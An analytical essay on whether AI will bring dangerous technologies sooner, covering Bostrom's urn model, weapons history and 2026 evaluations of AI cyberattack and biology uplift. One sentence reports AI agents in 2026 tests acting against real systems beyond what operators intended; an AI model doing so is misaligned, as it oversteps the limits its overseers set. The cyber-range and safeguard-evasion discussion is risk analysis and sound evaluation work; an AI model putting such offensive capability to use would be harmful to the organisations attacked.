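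Drug approvals can't yet show how much AI has helped. If trials take six years, a drug designed with AI in 2023 can't reach patients before 2029, so the lack of a surge in new drugs today is poor evidence that AI doesn't help. Most drugs approved in the next year or two will have entered trials before today's AI existed, so a surge in that period wouldn't be good evidence of AI's help either. Approvals per unit of research effort had also partly recovered by 2014, well before language models became useful.

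### How long a speedup would take to show

To see whether discoveries are coming closer together, researchers need to list in advance which discoveries will count. Otherwise, the list would have the same bias towards recent events as Modis's milestones. The Millennium Prize problems are a good model, because nobody can add an easy one after an AI system has solved it. Other fields could draw up similar lists, such as diseases with no effective treatment or materials with properties nobody has yet achieved, and record when each problem is solved.

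Even with a perfect list, a modest speedup would be hard to tell from chance for a long time. Suppose a field normally makes four major discoveries a year, at random times. If AI doubles that rate, the field should make about eight in the next year. A field that hadn't sped up would have about a 5% chance of making eight or more, so one year is just about enough to notice the doubling. The table gives the time needed for other rates, keeping the chance of a false alarm at about 5% or less.

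| Usual rate of discovery | Time for a doubling to show | Time for a tenfold speedup to show |
|---|---|---|
| Four a year | 1 year | 18 days |
| One a year | 4 years | 10 weeks |
| One a decade | 40 years | 2 years |

These times assume that discoveries then arrive at exactly the new average rate. In practice, a speedup would often take longer to detect, because the number of basic innovations has varied more from period to period than chance alone would produce.

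In a field with one major discovery every ten years, a doubling like the one METR reports could therefore go on for decades before the dates of those discoveries confirmed it. A tenfold speedup would be much easier to notice. The length of individual projects would be better evidence of smaller changes, because such a field may still finish hundreds of projects a year. Researchers would need to record when each project started, because papers and patents rarely show it.

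## Whether dangerous technologies arrive in step with discovery

If AI speeds up discovery tenfold, dangerous technologies will arrive ten times as fast only if they remain the same share of all discoveries. That share could change, because some fields produce more dangerous technologies than others and people can partly control which ideas become weapons. Nuclear physics led to the atomic bomb, but most fields have produced nothing comparable.

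### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or do both harm and good. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

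Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as grey because their materials are very hard to produce. But when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known this. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a bomb from everyday materials. In that scenario, governments could not have kept the secret for long, and many cities would have been destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen.

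Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world is governed very differently by then. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

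Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could bring this about.

| Type | How the harm comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives carry it out | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful states gain a strong incentive to use a destructive weapon | A nuclear first strike that leaves the other side unable to retaliate |
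| 2b | A great many people each do slight damage because it benefits them | Global warming several times as severe as the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk and causes a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

A discovery can create a type 2a danger without being a weapon, so a count of new weapons would miss some dangerous discoveries. A reliable way to track submarines, for example, could lead a nuclear power to believe it could destroy its rival's missiles in one strike. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about a truly effective missile defence.

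### How long until the next dangerous discovery

In a simple model of the urn, people make *r* discoveries a year and a fixed share *p* of them is dangerous, so a dangerous one arrives every 1/(*pr*) years on average. In the earlier invented example, with four discoveries a year and one in a hundred dangerous, the average wait is 25 years.

The chance that *N* discoveries include at least one dangerous one is

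1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

which depends on the number of discoveries and not on how fast people make them.

| Discoveries | Chance of at least one dangerous one | Time at 4 a year | Time at 40 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 6 years | 7.5 months |
| 100 | 63% | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| 300 | 95% | 75 years | 7.5 years |

In this model, AI brings a dangerous discovery sooner but doesn't change whether people eventually make it. A tenfold speedup raises the chance that they make it within a decade from 33% to 98%.

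80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* quotes an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 from human-made risks that nobody has foreseen at one in 30. If that risk comes entirely from new discoveries, and AI fits the century's discoveries into a decade, most of the one in 30 would fall within that decade. (Ord may already have allowed for some acceleration.)

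Civilisation has survived every invention so far, but that is poor evidence that an equally long run of further discoveries will be safe. Suppose that people have made 10,000 discoveries and none has destroyed civilisation. If one discovery in 3,300 were that dangerous, there would have been only about a 5% chance of such a run, so the true share is probably lower. But at that same share, the next 10,000 discoveries would have a 95% chance of including one that destroys civilisation, and AI could bring those discoveries in far fewer years. The record is also biased, since nobody would be around to study it if civilisation had already been destroyed.

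A commenter in the forum thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objects that the urn makes disaster look more inevitable than it is, but notes that Bostrom doesn't say it is inevitable. The inevitability comes from the model's fixed share of black balls. If *p* stays constant and above zero, the chance of drawing a black ball approaches certainty as *N* grows. But if *p* starts at one in a hundred and halves after every 50 draws, the chance of ever drawing one is only about 63%.

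### Why the share might change

The share of discoveries that are dangerous can change as a field matures. Nuclear physicists went from the idea of a chain reaction to the hydrogen bomb in under twenty years. They have made many discoveries since, but none has led to a weapon that was as large an advance. In biology, more of the dangerous abilities may come later, as scientists learn to design organisms and not just study them.

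*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) uses an imaginary planet to show how late a danger could appear. The planet's sand is magnesium, and its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires. The inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, and would have no reason to fear it until they understood a good deal of chemistry. They could then start a fire that would spread across the planet.

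Nielsen also disputes the idea that people draw at random. He argues that dangerous weapons usually come from a search that better understanding makes possible. The Manhattan Project, which cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, is an example. The absence of a particular danger in nature is not reassuring either, because a random process covers the possibilities far more slowly than somebody who knows what to look for.

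This seems right to me of the weapons that have mattered most, and it makes *p* partly a matter of choice.

If governments double the share of research that goes into weapons while AI makes all research ten times as fast, dangerous discoveries will come 20 times as fast.

Bostrom accepts that the simple urn needs corrections. Some balls are tied together, so pulling one out brings others with it. If dangerous discoveries come in groups of four, the example above gives one group every century instead of one discovery every 25 years. The average is the same, but people would see long quiet periods followed by several new dangers at once. He also pictures a crowd reaching into the urn, competing for gold, glory and citations, which makes it hard for any one person to stop the rest.

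How dangerous a technology is can also depend on when people discover it. Nielsen points out that whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems already cope with it. A pathogen that could kill millions today might be a minor problem in a world with fast vaccines and clean indoor air.

### Holding back

Restraint lowers *p* directly. To cancel a tenfold speedup, societies would have to prevent nine out of ten of the dangerous discoveries they would otherwise make.

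80,000 Hours credits treaties and diplomatic norms with limiting the use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from even developing or keeping biological weapons. But the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, so a treaty doesn't necessarily stop the research.

Scientists can sometimes spot a danger before anyone has created it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, a warning that scientists published in *Science* in December 2024. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and our immune systems would have little ability to fight them. In Bostrom's urn analogy, some balls have a texture that hints at their colour, so people can avoid drawing those that seem dangerous.

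The clues aren't reliable, though. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". Near the end of the Second World War, Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, said the atomic bomb would never go off. In 1954, a hydrogen bomb test released 15 megatons of energy (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), when American scientists had expected four to eight.

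Warnings can also backfire. Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions, but he could hardly convince them without explaining the danger. He and Albert Einstein then warned President Roosevelt, and the American government responded by building the bomb. Nielsen thinks early warnings about AI similarly inspired some of the people who founded the leading AI companies.

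Restraint is hardest when many groups could do the work. If 20 laboratories could each make a dangerous discovery, and each has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is only 36%. With 100 laboratories, the chance is less than 1%. AI could make restraint harder by enabling more laboratories to do the research, even if none of them becomes more reckless.

Bostrom thinks it would be hopeless to try to stop research in general, and disastrous to succeed, because people would lose all the benefits of further progress. He favours avoiding a few especially dangerous lines of work, such as cheaper ways to make the material for nuclear bombs. Even if people eventually make every possible discovery, delaying a dangerous one can give them time to develop a defence first.

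### When AI speeds up some fields more than others

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computing more than fields that need slow experiments. If they are right, AI's effect on when dangerous technologies arrive depends on which fields those technologies come from.

Suppose that computing and the laboratory sciences each make two discoveries a year, and that a dangerous discovery comes every 25 years on average. If AI makes computing 20 times as fast and the laboratory sciences twice as fast, the total number of discoveries per year rises elevenfold. If three-quarters of the dangerous discoveries came from the laboratory before the speedup, they become 6.5 times as frequent, and the average wait for one falls to just under four years. If three-quarters came from computing, they become 15.5 times as frequent, and the wait falls to about 19 months.

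A dangerous technology may need both design and physical production. A computer could help design a weapon in a day, but someone still has to build it. For the atomic bomb, producing the material took most of the effort, and an AI system that produced Szilard's idea of a chain reaction sooner would not have removed that step. The dangerous technologies that AI speeds up most are therefore likely to be those that consist mainly of information, such as software for attacking computer networks.

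### Dangerous technologies since 1900

The historical record could in principle show whether dangerous technologies have arrived faster as discovery has grown, but the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

| Year | Technology | Reason to include it | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | Large-scale use of poison gas | A single attack could cause thousands of casualties | It never threatened a whole country |
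| 1936 | Nerve agents | They are far deadlier than earlier gases | They are hard to spread over a large area |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | One bomb can destroy a city | None |
| 1952 | Hydrogen bomb | It is hundreds of times as powerful as the first atomic bombs | It builds on the atomic bomb |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | It cuts the warning of an attack to about half an hour | It does little harm without a warhead |
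| 2005 | Recreation of the 1918 influenza virus | The original killed tens of millions of people | Many people now have some immunity |
| 2011 | Laboratory bird flu that spreads between mammals | It might be able to cause a pandemic | Nobody knows whether it would spread between people |

The gaps between the technologies on the full list are 21, 9, 7, 5, 48 and 6 years. The first four gaps shrink, but the fifth is much longer. Someone extrapolating from the first four in 1957 might have expected another dangerous technology by about 1961. Without the hydrogen bomb and the missile, which followed from the atomic bomb or its delivery, the gaps are 21, 9, 60 and 6 years, with no clear trend.

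Only the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War have a good case for inclusion on the list under Bostrom's standard of 15% of the world's population. With only one event since 1900, there are no intervals between events to measure. If such events happen at random and at a constant rate, one event in 127 years is consistent with an average wait of between 23 and about 5,000 years.

The list does fit badly with the version of the model in which discoveries have grown at 4% a year since 1900 and a fixed share have been dangerous. In that version, only about 6% of the dangerous discoveries should have arrived by 1957, and half should have arrived since 2009. In the shorter list, which treats the nuclear weapons as one technology, three of the five arrived by 1957. The chance of at least three arriving that early would be about one in 600, compared with about 40% if discoveries had arrived at a constant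 rate.

This could mean that the number of important discoveries has not grown exponentially, that a falling share of them has been dangerous, or that recent dangers are missing from the list. Governments keep weapons secret (the Allies learned of Germany's nerve agents only in 1945), and it can take years to recognise that a discovery is dangerous. The list has only five entries, chosen by hand, so it can't show which explanation is right. But it does not support the claim that dangerous technologies have already been arriving at an exponentially rising rate.

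### The world's explosive power

Explosive power is easier to measure than the number of dangerous technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. That averages about one doubling every four and a half years.

An average growth rate hides how unevenly the power of bombs rose. The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War had the power of several tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had the power of 15,000 tons, a more than thousandfold increase in one step. The power of the largest bomb rose another thousandfold by the American test of 1954, doubling about every ten months. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961, and nobody has tested a larger one since.

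The total then fell. Bostrom gives a peak of 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and the world now has roughly 12,000. If explosive power had kept doubling every four and a half years after the mid-1980s, it would now be more than 500 times its peak.

Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* covers 1945 to 2010 and counts only long-range warheads that missiles, bombers and submarines could carry in one strike. It gives extra weight to smaller warheads, which do more damage for their energy, so two smaller warheads can count for more than one large warhead with the same total energy. How large an arsenal appears therefore depends on the measure used.

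The number of warheads fell because governments decided to have fewer, even though they still knew how to make them. Explosive power has therefore depended on what governments chose to build as much as on what scientists discovered. Its history is good evidence that one discovery can cause a jump in destructive power, but not that such jumps come at regular intervals.

### Which technologies might come next

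MacAskill and Moorhouse name four kinds of destructive technology that rapid progress could bring. The last column of the table, which goes beyond their account, gives the main remaining obstacle to each.

| Technology | What they fear | What is mainly missing |
|---|---|---|
| New bioweapons | One release that kills most people on Earth | Biological knowledge and practical skill |
| Drone swarms | An armed drone the size of an insect for every person | Engineering and mass production |
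| Much larger nuclear arsenals | A war big enough to make a nuclear winter likely | Industrial capacity and a decision to build them |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Machines that build almost anything molecule by molecule, including other weapons | Fundamental discoveries |

Only atomically precise manufacturing clearly needs major new science. Governments already know how to build nuclear weapons, so they could build larger arsenals without new discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI and robots to expand industry as well as speed up research, and their argument that arsenals could grow rests on the industrial expansion.

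They calculate that one lethal drone for each person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. That is plausible, since eight billion drones of ten cubic centimetres each would fill a cube about 43 metres on each side. But a factory that made a million a day would need 22 years to produce them. Production is therefore a bigger obstacle than storage, although a much larger robotic industry could shorten that time considerably.

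Kurzweil's 25-year forecast from 2001 implied that something close to atomically precise manufacturing would exist by about 2026, but nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some form of atomically precise manufacturing must be possible, since living cells already assemble proteins from precise instructions. This is a good argument that physics allows it, but we can't tell from it how many discoveries the technology would take.

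There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of. As 80,000 Hours points out, physicists first conceived of nuclear weapons only twelve years before the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A list of dangerous technologies drawn up in 1930 would have left them out.

### When more people can use a dangerous technology

Wider access can increase the danger without new discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to make synthetic genes cheaper and to reduce the expertise needed to engineer a bioweapon.

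How fast this change happens depends on improvement rates, which vary widely. If the cost of a necessary step halves every ten months, as the cost of DNA sequencing did for a time, it falls a hundredfold in five and a half years, but the same fall takes 80 years at a halving time of twelve years. Sequencing only reads DNA, however, so its lower cost does not mean that writing DNA or growing a dangerous organism has become equally cheap.

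Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, and that no punishment would deter them. If the rate is exactly one in a million, the chance that at least one such person has the ability rises steeply as more people gain it.

| People able to use the technology | Chance that at least one is willing |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
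| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | More than 99.9% |

This assumes that people who are able to cause harm with a technology are as likely as anyone else to be willing to do so. Years of training and scrutiny from colleagues might make experts safer than average, or access to the technology might attract people who want to misuse it.

The number of such people needed to devastate civilisation depends on how much harm each could do. If it takes five semi-skilled people a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same group could release a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects civilisation to collapse within a few years.

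Nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be, so he treats it as roughly equally likely to let an average person kill a million people, ten million, and so on by powers of ten up to everyone. He concludes that halving the number of people with extreme motives would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Those figures follow if the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, because halving covers only 0.3 of one power. By the same reasoning, doubling the number of people with access would add only modestly to the risk, but a thousandfold increase, which is three powers of ten, could cover half the range or more.

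Nuclear weapons show how long a barrier to access can last. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did. Spies helped, but Bostrom thinks it would have needed only a year or two more without them. Yet more than eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have had one. The main ideas have long been public, but the materials remain scarce and governments watch them closely.

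A lack of practical skill can also be a barrier. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, sought nuclear and biological weapons in the 1990s. It killed people with nerve gas but nobody with a biological weapon. Its failure is only weak evidence that other groups would fail, especially if AI can give the kind of advice that once came only from an experienced colleague.

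80,000 Hours thinks terrorists and rogue states are less likely than large companies and major governments to control AI that can invent new weapons. But they might steal such a system, get around its safeguards, or use one that its developer has released for anyone to run. A software weapon could spread in the same way, without the scarce materials that have limited who can get nuclear weapons.

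Bostrom expects that a dangerous new biological technology might at first require specialised equipment and expert knowledge, and that it might take several years to become easy enough for an average person to use. During those years, laboratories could screen the people they hire and governments could prepare other defences. If AI made this process ten times as fast, five years of preparation would shrink to six months.

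## What AI has done so far in cyberattack and biology

By the end of 2026, AI models had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in real software and had broken into a well-protected test network without human help. In biology, the largest public trial so far found that AI gave novices no clear benefit in laboratory work, though it used models from mid-2025. Most of this evidence is about AI making known kinds of harm easier, and only some is about AI finding anything new.

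### How fast AI is improving at cyberattack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, measures their time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. Its method is like METR's, but it uses a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In each task, the model must find and exploit weaknesses in a small, self-contained system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trends. On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks,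 each of which would take an expert eight hours or more.

AISI doesn't know whether these two models are part of a new, faster trend or a one-time jump, and these tasks are now too easy to show which. The longest takes an expert only 12 hours. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, so a model's 16-minute horizon could really be ten or thirty minutes. But the doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and AISI gets 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

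These tests measure how well AI does things people already know how to do. The people who set the tasks planted the weaknesses, so a model that finds one makes a familiar kind of attack easier but doesn't discover anything new.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, not just part of one. The best known, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It completed 22 on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

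| Range | Target | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Network that includes industrial control systems | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
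| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones, since the increase from three successes to six could easily be due to chance. The result for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 attempts, is much clearer. A model with a success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of doing that.

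Zero Energy is also the most interesting of the three ranges because its designers planted no way in, so the models had to find their own, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. AISI spent five months building the network and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI saw the models do original security research, which it had not seen in earlier models.

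This is the best independent evidence that AI can find something new in this field, though the models found only ways into one artificial network.

That network was also easier to attack than a well-run real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network had automated protection but nobody watching it, and AISI had turned off one important security feature for technical reasons. A setup mistake let the models skip an early stage of the attack that AISI had meant to test. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that stop the public versions of the models from helping with attacks.

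Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But the NCSC also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the result as a minimum, because better tools or human guidance could improve on it.

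### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI sorts its models by how much harm they could do. For cyberattack, its models moved from "High", the second most serious level, to "Critical", the most serious, in about seven months.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model "hits" that level. In the model's official safety document, however, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High. It applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule it out.

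A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical.

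The seven months run from when OpenAI couldn't rule out High to when it was convinced of Critical. If the same standard is used for both levels, the gap is six months, from when OpenAI couldn't rule out High to when it couldn't rule out Critical. Neither figure is a growth rate, because nobody knows how far apart the two levels are. If Critical is only a little harder to reach than High, six months is unremarkable.

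OpenAI had more evidence for the second rating. In tests led by experts, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. In a separate test on 20 recently published flaws, it found two others that nobody had reported and exploited those too. But OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and decided what counted as passing.

Irregular, an outside evaluator, was less impressed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The disagreement may arise only because OpenAI and Irregular define "hardened" differently. Until evaluators agree on a standard set of targets, a "Critical" rating will be a poor guide to what a model could do to a hospital or a power company.

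### Flaws found and flaws repaired

An unknown flaw that an AI model finds in real software is a small discovery, and defenders have reported far more of these than have been reported from attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its model Mythos Preview so that they could check important software before criminals had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May.

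Repairs were much slower. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Anthropic had by then told the maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 of the flaws, and that they had repaired 97, or about 6%. The project was only six and a half weeks old, so this is weak evidence of how many they will eventually repair. Still, if all 97 repairs came during those weeks, repairing the rest at the same pace would take nearly two more years, not counting flaws Anthropic had yet to report.

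Anthropic says that progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depends on how fast they can check, report and repair them. People have become the bottleneck, as they did in Anthropic's code review.

Outsiders have found the figures hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. He also finds it odd that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, and thinks Anthropic's refusal to release details is a big problem. Garrity (2026) notes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the company did not update its public record of disclosed flaws for about three months. The total of 10,000 is therefore the developer's own count. The figure of 97 repairs is easier to believe, partly because it doesn't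 make anyone look good.

### Attacks on real organisations

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none so far has exploited a new kind of weakness. The AI agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. If AI were already giving attackers new abilities, unfamiliar kinds of attack should be appearing in real incidents.

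According to the NCSC, AI lets attackers work faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost, often with cheap models that anyone can download. This is one of the three ways that AI could matter: it has made known attacks easier and more frequent. A weakness that nobody had time to exploit becomes dangerous once an attack takes almost no effort.

In late November 2026, a cyberattack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take down its online services. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack. He didn't say what the AI had done, and his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI was involved (Martin 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Speed is some evidence that an attack was automated, but not that AI discovered anything.

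In several 2026 tests, AI agents also acted against real systems on their own. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these tests as going beyond what the operators intended.

AI has not caused a disaster on the scale that some people feared. Epoch AI reports that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests but caused no catastrophe when OpenAI released it. This is evidence against the idea that releasing such a model immediately leads to disaster. It is weaker evidence about what the model could do, because OpenAI released it with safeguards and attackers need time to learn new tools.

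### Biology: one large trial and its limits

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI companies' safety filters were off.

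The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Success was rarer than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%.

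The participants' partial progress is more informative. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main one. Overall, these models seem to have given beginners modest help, probably less than the experts expected.

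It is less clear what held people back. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things and not just read about them. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. But the AI models also made factual mistakes, especially in the DNA assembly task, and newer models may make fewer. Experts had thought growing cells was hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the beginners could do it with the internet alone. Hands-on know-how is a real barrier, but experts seem to be poor judges of which steps require it.

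AISI's result for planning was more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' findings, because a beginner can have a good plan and still fail to carry it out.

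Both studies measured how much easier AI makes a known task. Neither tested whether AI could invent a new biological weapon, or whether anyone would use one. Hong and colleagues also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### What developers conclude about biology

Only the developers have made public judgements about new weapons. Anthropic checks its models against two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It judges that its best models reach CB-1 but not CB-2. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. OpenAI likewise treats its recent models as High in biology.

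A company may say that a model has reached a threshold only because its tests no longer rule this out, so these verdicts don't measure how many people could now make a weapon. If the company is wrong, it adds some unnecessary safeguards, but if it wrongly says that a model has not reached a threshold, it may release something dangerous. It also has a commercial reason to reach that second verdict. Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 therefore needs outside checking more than its judgement on CB-1 does. The CB-2 judgement is also the only one of these biology findings that bears directly on whether AI would bring new weapons sooner.

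### Why the effect appears in software first

A model attacking a computer gets almost immediate feedback on whether each step worked, and it needs no materials. Retrying is also cheap. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took about 15 hours and cost $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took about 43 hours and cost $429.

Even an unreliable model is useful if it can easily try many times. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, as the first attempts on The Last Ones did, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. This works only if failed attempts have no consequences, as in AISI's early ranges, where the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, a defender who notices the first attempt may block the other nine.

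In Hong and colleagues' trial, by contrast, participants spent a total of about 23,000 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks, and nine people completed the core tasks. An AI model could not have repeated that work overnight. During training, models can practise tasks that a computer marks, but they cannot practise handling cells.

The same difference affects how soon anyone can measure progress. AISI can test a new model within weeks. Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial ended, and by then the companies had released better models. AI seems to have had less effect in biology partly because the evidence is older.

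Some of this carries over to physical technologies. Designing a component, planning an experiment and searching the literature all involve working with information, so AI should speed them up much as it speeds up software. But physical experiments limit weapons research just as they limit ordinary research, so AI should help least where the outcome depends on living things or on a scarce material.

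Software can also cause physical damage directly. The Cooling Tower range, which Mythos Preview completed only in a later version, includes the kind of computers that run industrial machinery. An attack that cut off a large country's electricity for months would meet the definition of a dangerous technology without anyone building a new machine. Nothing in AISI's results comes close to that, since the ranges are small simulated networks with no human defenders.

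### What would count as a dangerous technology arriving early

To show that AI brought a dangerous technology forward, someone would need evidence that the technology is new and could do harm on a very large scale, that AI did an essential part of the work, and that people would have taken much longer without it.

The last is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe the same years without AI. Recorded forecasts would help. If experts had said in 2025 that a certain kind of weapon was twenty years away, and a laboratory with AI produced it in 2028, the laboratory's records could show which steps the AI did and whether people had been stuck on them. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy is a small example of such a forecast. It shows that the models gained the ability sooner than AISI expected, but not that AI was the reason.

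Researchers could measure how often people independently find software flaws that an AI model has already found. If people found a tenth of the model's unrepaired flaws each year, the model would be about ten years ahead of them on average. If they found half each year, it would be only about two years ahead. Anthropic's backlog of unrepaired flaws would suit such a study if the company kept the details secret until the maintainers had repaired them.

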